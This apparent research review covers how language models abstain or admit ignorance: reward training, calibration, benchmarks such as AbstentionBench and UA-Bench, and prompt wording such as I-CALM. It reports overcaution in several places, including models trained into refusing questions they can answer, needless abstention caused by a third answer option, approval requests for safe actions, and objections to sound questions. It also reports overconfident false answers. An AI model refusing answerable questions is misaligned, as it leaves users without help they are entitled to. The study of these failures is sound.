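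TruthRL cut Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers on the CRAG questions without retrieved documents from 44.5% to 16.3%, while right answers fell only from 40.1% to 38.7%. The trained model kept its math ability, solving 84.6% of the problems that the R-Tuning version failed to solve. It abstained 84.5% of the time on a set of hard CRAG questions that almost no method got right.

Wei and colleagues conclude that the model has become better at recognizing the limits of its knowledge. Zhang and colleagues tested this by splitting the error rate into parts. Let $c$ be coverage and $r_0$ the error rate of the original model when it answers everything. The error rate among answered questions after training is

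$$r(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}.$$

$G_{\text{ans}}$ measures how much training improved the model's answers. It is the number of wrong answers that training corrected, minus the number of right answers it made wrong, as a share of the questions answered. $G_{\text{dis}}$ measures how well the model chooses when to abstain. It is the share of abstentions that fall on questions the original model would have got wrong. For the invented model in the first section, $r_0$ is 0.4, $c$ is 0.81, $G_{\text{ans}}$ is 0 and $G_{\text{dis}}$ is 160/190, or 0.84. The formula gives 0.296, the same 29.6% as before.

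Across nine combinations of model and dataset, TruthRL's $G_{\text{dis}}$ averaged 84.3%. Zhang and colleagues also tested the original models without abstention training, withholding the answers on which repeated samples agreed least in meaning so that coverage matched TruthRL's. These models' $G_{\text{dis}}$ averaged 84.6%. TruthRL still gave better answers, with a $G_{\text{ans}}$ of about 5%, but the training had mostly taught the models to act on a signal they already had. That is still useful when a user gets only one reply, because the alternative requires ten extra samples per question.

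### Why the reward doesn't set the answer rate

In principle, a developer could choose how cautious a model becomes by changing the reward for abstaining. If a right answer earns +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention $r$, an answer with probability $p$ of being right has a higher expected reward than abstaining when $2p - 1 > r$, or $p > (1+r)/2$. Abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 should therefore produce thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%.

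When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with these three rewards, it answered 73.9%, 72.7% and 72.7% of TriviaQA questions. Coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of their nine settings. In a wider test with the same model, raising the reward from −1 to −0.9, which corresponds to a threshold of only 5%, made coverage drop abruptly, and further increases made little difference. Wei and colleagues found more variation on CRAG with retrieved documents, where the three rewards gave abstention rates of 15%, 24% and 34%.

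Training can also lead a model to answer almost every question or almost none. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *UCPO*, gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount in between for expressing uncertainty. Qwen3-8B, which solved most of the math problems, hardly ever said it was uncertain. Llama-3.1-8B, which solved few, ended up saying so almost every time when the reward for uncertainty was 0.5 or more. Both results occur because each response's reward is compared with the group average, so an abstention scores below average when many of the other answers are right and above average when many are wrong.

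Some of this behavior earns the model more reward. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem should take a guaranteed 0.5 points instead of attempting it. But the model also stops attempting problems it could solve or learn to solve. To prevent this, Zeng and colleagues adjust the reward during training according to how often the model is right, wrong and uncertain. This worked better than fixed rewards on their math problems. But when Zhang and colleagues applied the method to factual questions, 32% of the answers the models gave were wrong on average. Using a probe to withhold the original models' least confident answers gave an error rate of 26% with the same share of questions answered.

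Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how a model can end up refusing questions that it can answer. In their account, it answers with probability $\sigma(v)$, where $v$ is an adjustable number and $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, known as a KL penalty, which should pull $v$ back towards its starting value $v_0$. If each question had its own $v$, training would change it at the rate

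$$\dot{v} = \sigma'(v)\left[\,p - (1-p)L - \beta(v - v_0)\right].$$

The first two terms in the brackets are the expected score for answering, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the pull. The factor $\sigma'(v) = \sigma(v)(1-\sigma(v))$ multiplies both the reward and the pull. It is close to zero once the model has drifted into almost always abstaining, so the reward and the pull then do very little to move the model back toward answering.

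With a separate $v$ for each question, this does little harm, because easy questions never drift that way. But a model uses the same parameters for all questions. If answering everything would lose points on average, training on the hard questions can teach the model to abstain on the easy ones too. The average reward rises towards zero as this happens, so a developer tracking it would see improvement.

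Che and colleagues reproduced this in Qwen2.5-1.5B. On 500 questions the model could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten training steps. When they forced it to answer, it was still right at least 94% of the time. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions in a control run, the median stayed at 1.000. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability fell just as fast, stayed low for about 6,000 steps and then largely recovered.

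They also found that GRPO can cancel the chosen penalty for wrong answers. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. When a group of $G$ replies contains one wrong answer and otherwise only abstentions, the result for the wrong answer is $-\sqrt{G-1}$ whatever the penalty was, so the model trains as if the penalty were 1. A developer who set a penalty of 9 to get a 90% threshold would instead push the model towards a 50% threshold.

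The experimental setup somewhat favors the theory, because Che and colleagues built the question mix to meet the conditions for collapse and had the model choose whether to answer or refuse with a single first token. To explain why TruthRL still succeeds, they note that TruthRL already uses a penalty of 1 and that its training questions may not have met those conditions.

This is also the most serious objection to the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues recommend, though they propose the rule for tests and the objection is to using it as a training reward, which several groups now do. Che and colleagues, who raise the objection, agree that the rule is right for a rational test-taker.

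### Rewards for accurate confidence

Another option is to have the model answer every question, state its confidence, and receive a reward for both. Damani and colleagues give 1 point for a right answer and subtract the squared gap between the stated confidence $q$ and the outcome. A right answer earns $1 - (1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

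$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2.$$

This is highest when $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. The model therefore does best by stating its true chance of being right, and it still gains by answering correctly more often.

On HotpotQA, accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% for training on correctness alone. Calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.03, and AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.69. On the other datasets, AUROC was 0.68, but calibration error was still 0.21. An 80% confidence threshold could therefore correspond to quite a different accuracy on questions unlike those in training.

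The formula also shows a weakness on hard questions. The slope of $p^2$ is $2p$, so a model that is almost always wrong gains little from improving and can end up giving wrong answers with a stated confidence of zero. Che and colleagues recommend giving correctness more weight than calibration to prevent this. Their own version, which read the confidence from the model's activations, didn't collapse in the tests where abstention training had failed.

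### Deciding outside the model

When a model is trained to state its confidence, a program can decide when to abstain, as in Moon's tests. Che and colleagues recommend this approach, and Zhang and colleagues tested a simple form of it that they call TAPS. They train the model only for accuracy, let it answer everything, and withhold answers that score below a threshold on a separate confidence estimate.

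When a probe supplied the estimate, an average of 26.0% of the answers TAPS released were wrong, compared with 27.4% for TruthRL at the same coverage. TAPS had fewer errors in 17 of 27 comparisons. Almost all the advantage came from Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, where the gap was 5 percentage points. TruthRL did slightly better on the other two models. TAPS beat R-Tuning by 8.1 points and UCPO by 9.4.

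The stronger argument for TAPS is that a developer can change how many questions it answers by adjusting a threshold, without retraining. Each TruthRL model has one answer rate, which its developer can't easily choose. TAPS also makes damage to the signal easier to repair, since a developer can fit a new probe after each round of training. Accuracy training may still be worthwhile even if it weakens the signal, because it improved the overall trade-off between errors and coverage in 28 of 36 combinations of model, dataset and confidence estimate.

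Zhang and colleagues fitted a separate probe for each model and dataset, and tested it on questions from the same dataset. A chatbot's users ask a wider range of questions than one dataset contains, and Moon's program missed its accuracy target on a new set of trivia questions.

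## Reasoning models on questions they cannot answer

A reasoning model writes out a chain of intermediate steps, sometimes thousands of tokens long, before it gives a final answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a June 2025 study by researchers at Meta, gave 20 models more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, mixed with answerable ones. Two reasoning models declined the unanswerable questions far less often than the models they were built from, although reasoning ought to help with "if you don't know" by giving a model room to list what a question requires and identify what is missing.

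### Six kinds of unanswerable question

| Kind | Example | What gives the problem away |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown answer | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics | Knowing that nobody has decided |
| Missing detail in the context | Which of two students wants to study science, when the text says only that both saw a counselor | The prompt |
| Unclear intent | When "we" last missed a basketball tournament | The prompt |
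| False premise | When George Orwell wrote "The Adventures of Tom Sawyer" | Knowing who wrote it |
| Outdated information | The current audience score of a TV series | Knowing that the answer changes |
| Subjective | Who is the most innovative living inventor | The prompt |

Most of the questions come from existing datasets. The researchers also made their own from three well-known math and science tests. They picked problems that open with some background, then made a second copy of each with only the final question.

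Models decline to answer in many ways, so a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads each response and judges whether it abstains. Asking for clarification or correcting a false premise counts as abstaining, as does "I don't know". The judge agreed with human labels 88% of the time, but that figure comes from responses by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, which are not reasoning models. The judge's prompt also includes a label showing whether the model should have abstained, which could bias its verdicts towards that label.

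The main score is *abstention recall*, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Most models rarely declined answerable questions, so they differ in recall.

### Reasoning models and the models they came from

Two of the reasoning models can be compared directly with the published models they were trained from. DeepSeek R1 Distill is Llama 3.3 70B further trained on reasoning from the much larger DeepSeek R1, and s1.1 is a reasoning version of Qwen2.5 32B.

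| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 | 80% | 43% |

Recall fell by 20 and 28 percentage points, which matches the average drop of 24% the paper reports. It also fell on the math and science questions, although reasoning training concentrates on those subjects.

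OpenAI's o1 fits the pattern less well. Its recall was 66%, close to GPT-4o's 69%, so extended reasoning doesn't have to make a model this much worse at abstaining. Size made little difference. Llama 3.1 had a recall of 66% with 8 billion parameters and 68% with 405 billion.

Part of the drop for s1.1 may come from the test. Kirichenko and colleagues capped its reasoning at about 4,000 tokens and then added the words "Final Answer:", which may discourage a model from saying there is no answer.

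They also varied how long the models could reason, from 512 to 4,096 tokens. With more reasoning, s1.1 got more answerable questions right, but its abstention recall stayed flat on one set of math problems and fell on another. R1 Distill showed a similar trend on the harder questions. On the science questions, o1's abstention recall was 63% at low effort, 78% at the default setting and 60% at high effort. On two math sets, the effort setting changed o1's recall by at most 3 points.

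A purpose-written system prompt raised recall in both ordinary and reasoning models without causing many more refusals of answerable questions. It told them to reply "I don't know" instead of guessing when the evidence was insufficient, and to ask for clarification when a question was unclear or rested on a wrong assumption. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that a prompt can fix what they call an inability to reason about uncertainty. But if a few sentences raise recall, the models must already have been able to recognize some of the unanswerable questions they were answering.

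### A ladder of unknown length

One of the shortened math problems asks how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down a wall when it is 3 meters above the ground. The missing background gave the ladder's length and how fast its foot was moving. Without it, none of the four options can be justified.

Near the start of its reasoning, s1.1 writes that the problem doesn't state the length and that the user may have forgotten to include it. It later adds that no speed is given either. Then it tries lengths of 5, 6 and 3√2 meters to see whether any leads to one of the options. The reasoning breaks off without settling the matter, shortly after s1.1 calls 6√2 meters per second a very high speed. The final answer is "6*sqrt(2) B", with no mention of the missing length.

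Kirichenko and colleagues had the judge read the reasoning as well as the final answer to see how common such doubts are. The judge then counted more abstentions on unanswerable questions, but also more on answerable ones. Models like s1.1 learn to write "Wait" and criticize their own work whatever the question, so a single expression of doubt in the reasoning doesn't show that the model has found a real problem.

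### An unanswerable question and an unknown answer

To recognize that nobody could answer the ladder question, a model has to compare what the problem needs with what it supplies. Somebody does know the birthplace of the obscure painter from the first section, so to decline that question, a model has to judge its own memory. AbstentionBench mostly tests the first kind of check, though a model also needs some knowledge of the world to spot a false premise or an outdated fact.

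*Beyond "I Don't Know"* introduces UA-Bench, a set of over 3,500 questions. For each question, a model has to give an answer, say "data uncertain" if the question is ambiguous or incomplete, or say "model uncertain" if the question is sound but beyond its ability. The answerable questions are hard. They are olympiad math problems and multi-step factual questions that usually need a search, which the model has to answer without one. The unanswerable questions are math problems with a missing premise and commonsense questions with no objective answer.

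The score for recognizing model uncertainty uses only the answerable questions that a model failed. Let $R$ be the share of those failures that it labels "model uncertain", and $W$ the share of unanswerable questions to which it wrongly gives the same label. The score is an F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, and here it simplifies to

$$F_1 = \frac{2R}{1 + R + W}.$$

On the factual set, Qwen3-8B without its thinking mode scored 69.8% for recognizing flawed questions but only 4.0% for recognizing its own limits. Since $W$ lies between 0 and 1, a score of 4.0% means it identified between 2% and 4% of its own failures.

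The imbalance can also be reversed. On the math questions, GPT-4o mini scored 74.9% on flawed questions and 8.0% on questions beyond its own limits, while GPT-5 mini scored 60.2% and 89.5%. Success with one kind of question is therefore poor evidence of success with the other.

UA-Bench includes five sizes of Qwen3 with and without thinking. The table gives their scores for recognizing their own limits.

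| Qwen3 model | Factual, no thinking | Factual, thinking | Math, no thinking | Math, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 19.7% | 19.3% | 36.6% | 12.7% |
| 4B | 7.6% | 19.0% | 23.3% | 10.9% |
| 8B | 4.0% | 35.6% | 24.5% | 18.7% |
| 32B | 55.2% | 65.0% | 52.2% | 35.0% |
| 235B | 53.2% | 40.5% | 84.8% | 0.0% |

On math, all five models did worse with thinking, and the largest went from recognizing most of its failures to recognizing essentially none. The paper suggests that models trained heavily on reasoning come to expect a solution, so when they fail to find one, they attribute the failure to the question. On factual questions, however, three of the five did better with thinking, so this evidence does not support a general claim that reasoning damages self-knowledge.

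The math comparison is also complicated because each model's score depends on its own failures. Qwen3-8B failed 46% of the olympiad problems without thinking but only 22% with it, and the problems it still failed may be ones where errors are unusually hard to notice.

Models often decline for the wrong reason. When asked which joke an editor removed from Wikipedia's "Dragon" page on a leap day before 2008, models that don't know the answer often call the question vague or unverifiable, even though it is precise. They make the opposite error when a problem leaves out necessary information. For example, one problem gives a chocolate maker's output only as a multiple of another's and asks for the total. Models introduce symbols for the unknown quantities, fail to solve for them, and attribute the failure to their own limited ability. Either mistake leads to the wrong next step, since a user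 can supply a missing number but can't help with a fact that the model should look up.

The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, a test of false claims in three-turn conversations about law, research, medicine and programming. Reasoning generally reduced false claims, but DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its chat model. Models that reasoned more also wrote longer answers with more claims, which gave them more chances to be wrong.

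### Three possible causes

One explanation is that reasoning models train on problems that always have an answer, so declining never earns a reward. Kirichenko and colleagues looked for this effect in Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers lowered abstention recall from 53% to 51% in the 8-billion-parameter version and from 67% to 66% in the 70-billion-parameter version. These drops fit this explanation but are far smaller than those of R1 Distill and s1.1.

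*Beyond "I Don't Know"* reports a more direct test, in which Qwen3-4B was trained by reinforcement learning on answerable math problems alone. Accuracy on the UA-Bench math questions hardly changed, from 72.3% to 72.7%, but the score for recognizing flawed questions fell from 68.6% to 21.4%. On the factual set, that score rose slightly, from 67.6% to 69.6%, so the damage was mostly confined to math.

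They then trained another copy on a mixture of ordinary problems, problems with missing conditions and problems rewritten to be too hard for the model. It earned +1 for a correct answer or a correct label, 0 for saying "model uncertain" about an ordinary problem it couldn't solve, and −1 otherwise. Its score for flawed math questions stayed at 68.5%, and its score for recognizing its own limits rose from 23.3% to 53.5%. Although the training contained only math, some of what it learned carried over to factual questions, where its score for recognizing its own limits rose from 7.6% to 20.7%. They changed the problems and the reward together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

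A second explanation is that reasoning lets a model fill in missing facts. s1.1 does this in the ladder example, and the drop in abstention with longer reasoning fits the idea. But neither study isolates this step, for example by preventing a model from making assumptions and checking whether it then abstains. Models without extended reasoning also invent facts. Asked about the two students, OLMo 7B quoted a sentence about their preferred subjects that wasn't in the prompt.

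Writing an argument may also make a model more confident in the conclusion, because it treats its earlier guesses as established in later steps. Neither AbstentionBench nor UA-Bench tests this. An experiment could measure a model's confidence in the same wrong answer with its reasoning present and with it removed. Of the three explanations, only training on answerable problems has direct experimental support so far.

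### Stopping when doubts accumulate

A separate program can act on doubts that a model writes down but ignores. In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a program that counts expressions of doubt as the model reasons and stops the model when there are too many. The program can then reply "I don't know" or ask the user for the missing detail.

They started with 400 grade-school math problems, each in a complete version and one with information removed. By comparing the reasoning that four models wrote for the two versions, they found 102 telling phrases, such as "without the details". Since models also express doubt about questions they can answer, the program needs to know how much doubt is normal. It measures the density of doubt in the first $\ell$ tokens of a reasoning trace $T$:

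$$u(T;\ell) = \frac{\text{number of doubt phrases in the first } \ell \text{ tokens}}{\ell}$$

The program checks this density every 250 tokens. To set the threshold, a developer collects the model's reasoning on answerable questions and records the highest density in each trace. With 199 traces and a 5% limit on unnecessary stops, the threshold is the 190th smallest of these peaks. A new trace from the same kind of answerable question then has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding it. The developer doesn't need examples of flawed questions, which are hard to anticipate.

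Xie and colleagues also tried a second rule, which measures the gaps between doubt phrases and stops the model when the phrases come faster than usual. In tests on 12 reasoning models, stopping early saved computation and made the results more reliable, especially in math. They set the threshold on different kinds of questions from those they used to measure performance. The 5% guarantee doesn't cover this mismatch, which would often occur in real use.

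Both rules work only when the model expresses its doubt in its reasoning, so they suit questions that are visibly missing information. A model that confidently misremembers a date may never write any of the 102 phrases.

### Whether newer models abstain better

The latest rankings mostly cover questions that have answers the model doesn't know. The questions in AA-Omniscience, the factual test described in the first section, have answers, so a high score is no evidence that a model would notice when a problem leaves out the length of a ladder. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview lists factual hallucinations and false premises as separate evaluations.

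The best models have improved a great deal on AA-Omniscience. In November 2025, only four of 40 models gave more right answers than wrong ones, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, and Gemini 3 Pro led with a net score of 13. In the October 2026 version, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, and Artificial Analysis puts Claude Opus 5.5 second with 48, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The newer version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores.

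The main difference between the two Gemini models is that Carbon gives fewer wrong answers. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, so it answered about 40% of all questions wrongly. Carbon gets roughly 59% right and 5% wrong. Its knowledge has probably improved by more than the 5-point gain in accuracy, because its questions were harder.

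More than 90% of the answers Carbon gives are right, while no model gets more than 68% of all the questions right. Carbon must therefore be abstaining mostly on questions it would have got wrong, rather than at random.

Google had already made much of this change by early 2026. In Artificial Analysis's March 2026 standings, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same accuracy, 56% and 55%. But 3.1 Pro's hallucination rate was only 50%, according to bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 на вершине рейтинга ИИ* (2026), so it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, a little over half as many as 3 Pro.

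In other developers' models, higher accuracy doesn't guarantee better abstention. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model in April 2026 but had a hallucination rate of 86%, according to bb.lv. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy but 15th for avoiding wrong answers. The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* reports that Grok 4.20 set a record for the lowest hallucination rate, about 22%, even though it was well behind the leaders in general ability.

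A model can also get a low hallucination rate by answering fewer questions. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate in the October 2026 standings, 4%, but its net score isn't in the top three. That score is 46 or less, so the model can have answered at most about half of the questions.

Newer models do not always abstain more reliably than their predecessors. On factual questions without access to sources, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its score after subtracting errors was slightly lower. In testing Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about.

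## How the wording of the instruction changes the result

The mildest wording permits a model to admit ignorance. Anthropic's *Minimizing hallucinations*, an older page of developer documentation, called this "giving Claude an out". Its sample system prompt instructed the model to "simply say" so if it was unsure. The sample question was about the capital of Burkina Faso, which any recent model knows, so the example doesn't show whether the permission works.

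Anthropic still recommends giving a model permission to say it doesn't know. On its current page, *Reduce hallucinations*, it claims that this "can drastically reduce false information" but gives no figures. A model that declined every question would also reduce false information, so a lower error count would not be enough to show that the advice is good.

Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that a broad "do not guess" instruction can make a model stop doing basic arithmetic or combining facts from different parts of a document. It recommends stating what the model may base its deductions on. For obscure topics, it suggests having the model first verify that it has the information, and write "No Info" and stop if it can't.

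OpenAI's advice has changed with its models. The *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* (2025) suggested telling the model not to fabricate exact figures when uncertain, and to reread high-risk answers for unsupported claims. The *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* reserves words like "NEVER" for rules without exceptions and recommends decision rules for judgement calls. *Using GPT-6.2* has no "I don't know" clause, and advises letting the model state a reasonable assumption and carry on when a detail is unclear. That makes sense for a long task, but a stated assumption is still a guess when the question is factual.

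None of these guides gives error rates for different ways of asking a model to admit ignorance.

### A prompt that offers points for abstaining

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, measured several of these forms. I-CALM is a prompt that needs no training and no access to the model's internals. It permits "I don't know" and adds three things:

- a score, with 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know";
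- a request to state confidence as a number between 0 and 1;
- five short norms in the system prompt, about truthfulness, humility, evidence, responsibility and clarity.

With that score, the model should answer only above 70% confidence.

The main test used PopQA, a set of 14,267 factual questions, many about obscure subjects. Whenever a model abstained, it also had to give a best guess, which shows whether it would have been right. The models were Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Llama 3 8B and GPT-5 mini with minimal reasoning. (The appendix lists GPT-5.5's identifier for GPT-5 mini, so it isn't certain which of the two ran.)

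Zong and colleagues compared I-CALM with a bare permission, "If you truly don't know, first say 'I don't know.'" They also compared it with a prompt that included the permission and the confidence request but no score or norms. For this second comparison, a program ranked all the answers, including the best guesses, by stated confidence and released the highest-ranked ones until it had answered as many questions as I-CALM did.

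| Model | Wrong, no instruction | Bare permission: answered | Bare permission: wrong | I-CALM: answered | I-CALM: wrong | Ranking, same coverage as I-CALM: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 53.3% | 29.0% | 22.0% | 56.4% | 35.5% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44.4% | 70.4% | 32.5% | 70.6% | 32.2% | 33.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.3% | 0.2% | 12.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% | 57.1% |

("Wrong" is the share of the answers given.)

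Given the same permission, Gemini answered 70% of the questions and Llama answered almost none. GPT-5 mini's error rate fell by more than half, but it also withheld 53% of the answers it would have got right.

### Better judgement or only more abstention

I-CALM lowered the error rate of all three models, but all three also answered fewer questions. A stricter cut-off on the same confidence would also do both. Comparing error rates at equal coverage separates the effect of answering fewer questions from other improvements. If two methods answer the same number of questions and one makes fewer errors, it selected its questions better or gave better answers.

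By that test, I-CALM helped Llama, made no clear difference to Gemini and did worse than the ranking on GPT-5 mini. The margins of error are about one percentage point. Gemini answered equally often with the bare permission and with I-CALM, so the two wordings can be compared directly. Its error rates were 32.5% and 32.2% respectively, so the score, the confidence request and the norms together brought no measurable improvement over the one-sentence permission.

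Zong and colleagues put more weight on a different measure, which they report as 28.7% better on average than for the strongest baseline at equal coverage. It combines the share of errors the model withholds with the share of right answers it keeps:

$$J = \text{errors withheld} + \text{right answers kept} - 1.$$

The hypothetical model from the first section withholds 40% of its wrong answers and gives 95% of its right ones, so its $J$ is 0.35. The 28.7% gain is the average of a 78% gain for Llama, a 16% gain for Gemini and an 8% loss for GPT-5 mini.

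$J$ can also rise without any improvement in judgement. A model that answers everything scores 0, as does one that declines everything, while a model with any ability to tell what it knows from what it doesn't scores above 0 at some rate of abstention in between. Getting an overconfident model to abstain at all will therefore usually raise its $J$. In the paper, $J$ was also highest with the full prompt in 14 of 15 further combinations of model and dataset, but the other prompts in that comparison led to less abstention, so the higher $J$ may not reflect better judgement.

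The best guesses are another weak point because the model makes them with the same prompt in place. If the prompt makes it guess badly, its abstentions look more justified than they were. Llama got about 31% of all questions right with no instruction, but only about 27% with I-CALM, counting its best guesses.

The evidence that the wording mostly moved a threshold is more direct for GPT-5 mini. Zong and colleagues tried many versions of the score, with and without the norms, and the error rates plotted against abstention fell close to a single curve. With the norms, no penalty and 0.4 points for abstaining, the model answered 67.7% of the questions and got 41.4% of those wrong. Without the norms, but with a one-point penalty and 0.6 points for abstaining, it answered 68.2% and got 41.8% of those wrong. $J$ was 0.381 in both cases.

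### What each part of I-CALM adds

Zong and colleagues removed one part at a time from GPT-5 mini's prompt. When they removed the score, the model answered 76% of the questions instead of 56%, and 43% of its answers were wrong instead of 36%. When they removed the norms instead, it answered about 69% of the questions, and 42% of its answers were wrong.

Removing the confidence request had the opposite effect, reducing coverage to 25%, with 26% of the answers wrong. Both figures are worse than with the bare permission, where the model answered 29% of the questions and got 22% of those answers wrong. So on this model, the score and the norms made results worse unless the prompt also included the confidence request.

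In the format I-CALM prescribes, the model writes its confidence after the answer, so it has already answered or declined by the time it writes the number. Asking for the number may help because it lets the model give a doubtful answer and mark it with low confidence, instead of having to either decline or answer without qualification. I-CALM doesn't test Google's recommendation to have the model write out the check before answering. Even if the model did so, it might not act on the result, as Cao and colleagues found when models scored their chances before solving a problem.

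Including a score in the prompt seems to matter more than the values it sets. Rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for abstaining should produce thresholds of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, but GPT-5 mini's coverage with the full prompt was 59%, 56%, 59% and 61%. Raising the penalty for an error from 1 point to 100 should have stopped the model from answering unless it was over 99% sure, but the error rate stayed at about 42%. When abstaining was worth 40 points and a right answer only 1, the model should never have answered, but it still gave 68% of the right answers it had.

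With the standard I-CALM prompt, GPT-5 mini earned 4,823 points under the scoring rule it was given. It would have earned 5,707 by saying "I don't know" to every question.

The norms were also tested singly. The table shows the results for GPT-5 mini, with the score and the confidence request in place throughout. (The coverage figures for single norms follow from the published point totals.)

| Norms in the prompt | Answered | Wrong among answers | Wrong counting best guesses |
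|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 41.8% | 55.5% |
| Truthfulness | 59% | 37.9% | 56.2% |
| Respect and humility | 59% | 37.9% | 56.5% |
| No assumptions without evidence | 56% | 36.5% | 61.4% |
| Responsibility for one's words | 63% | 39.5% | 57.5% |
| Reason, clarity and understanding | 60% | 38.3% | 56.2% |
| All five | 56% | 35.5% | 55.0% |

Every norm made the model abstain more, including the one about clarity, which doesn't mention doubt. Zong and colleagues conclude that the norms have more effect than any extra text would, because different norms affected different measures. They may be right, but they didn't test the obvious control of five irrelevant principles of the same length.

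Of the five norms, the one against assumptions is the closest to a "never guess" rule. On its own, it cut coverage as much as all five together, with an error rate only one point higher. But it also raised the share of wrong answers, counting best guesses, from 55.5% to 61.4%. Banning unsupported assumptions apparently makes the model worse at guessing when it is then asked to guess, which fits Google's warning that models over-apply such bans.

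I-CALM most clearly helped GPT-5 mini by making its stated confidence more accurate. Calibration error over all questions fell from 0.17 with the plainer confidence prompt to 0.10. Llama's calibration error was still 0.50 on the questions it answered.

### Objecting to sound questions

A model can also comply with an instruction without making the judgement it calls for. Wagner (2026) tested this in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* with questions that users had posted to a Reddit forum, some of which rest on a false assumption. The model can't tell which ones do from the prompt alone, so it has to rely on what it knows.

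In a pilot with hypotheses and design fixed in advance, Wagner gave Llama-3.1-8B 120 questions with a false premise and 120 sound ones. When simply asked to answer, the model didn't explicitly object to any of the false premises. When Wagner added an instruction to "briefly point out what is wrong" with any false assumption instead of answering, the model objected to 74% of the false premises, but also to 57% of the sound questions. In one case, it said that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic.

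About a quarter of the questions in the original collection have a false premise. At that rate, only 30% of the model's objections would be to questions with a false premise. Even those objections often failed to identify the actual error. An automated comparison with human-written corrections confirmed only 53% of Llama's explicit objections to false premises, though it may have missed some correct ones that were worded differently.

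The 17-point gap between the two kinds of question suggests that Llama used some judgement. Qwen2.5-7B showed none. When told to look for faults, it objected to 76% of false premises and 78% of sound questions. But when Wagner asked it directly whether the premises were sound, it approved of nearly everything, with an average score of 0.93 for sound questions and 0.84 for false ones, where 1 means certainly sound.

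A probe on both models' activations separated sound from false premises better than asking the model did, with an AUROC of just over 0.7 compared with about 0.65. Wagner used the probe to pick the most suspicious 35% of questions and added the extra instruction only to those. Llama then objected to 42% of false premises and 14% of sound questions, a gap of 28 points. Picking the same number of questions at random gave 26% and 20%. The wording of the instruction was the same in every case, so the improvement came from a better check of the premises.

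This pilot used two small models and 120 questions of each kind, and larger models may well do better. The detector counted only explicit objections, so it may have missed gentler corrections in the plain condition. The system prompt in AbstentionBench included a similar line about wrong assumptions and caused few extra refusals of answerable questions.

The user's wording can also make a model less likely to correct a false premise. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) finds this effect in routine task requests, using 300 false premises in requests such as "Explain why GPT-4's parameter count reached 10 trillion." A request to explain a figure implies that the figure is correct, so an instruction to check premises has to counteract that implication.

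### Wording that causes needless abstention

Offering models the option to abstain can itself produce false negatives. Adding an "Unknown" option to the true-or-false tests in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* lowered accuracy by an average of 19.8 percentage points, and the models abstained on up to about a third of the questions. Synonyms of "Unknown" had a similar effect, but so did random unrelated words, so the models must have been reacting partly to the presence of a third option, regardless of its meaning.

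The same change made little difference on multiple-choice science and medical questions. Before the change, the models got 83% to 99% of those right, compared with 62% to 88% of the true-or-false questions, so the extra option may have mattered less because they had less doubt. Developers can't assume that a permission is harmless on one kind of question because it is harmless on another.

Evidence about paraphrases is limited. Zong and colleagues reworded their confidence request in several ways for GPT-4o mini, and the model's accuracy and calibration barely changed. They don't report whether the rewording changed how often it abstained, but Kumaran and colleagues found that paraphrasing their threshold prompt changed Gemma's abstention rate a lot.

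Google advises putting the most important restrictions at the end of a prompt, because Gemini 3 may drop them from a complex prompt if they come too early, but it gives no measurements. Xu and colleagues found that models broke early constraints no more often than recent ones, but their study varied the position across the turns of a conversation rather than within one prompt.

Repeating the instruction may also matter. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* warns that repeating rules such as "ask first" can lead the model to request approval for safe, expected actions. Repeating "if you are unsure, say so" could similarly make a model abstain needlessly. None of these studies isolates repetition, emphatic wording or worked examples of abstaining, so the effect of each on false negatives is unknown.

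### Writing and testing the instruction

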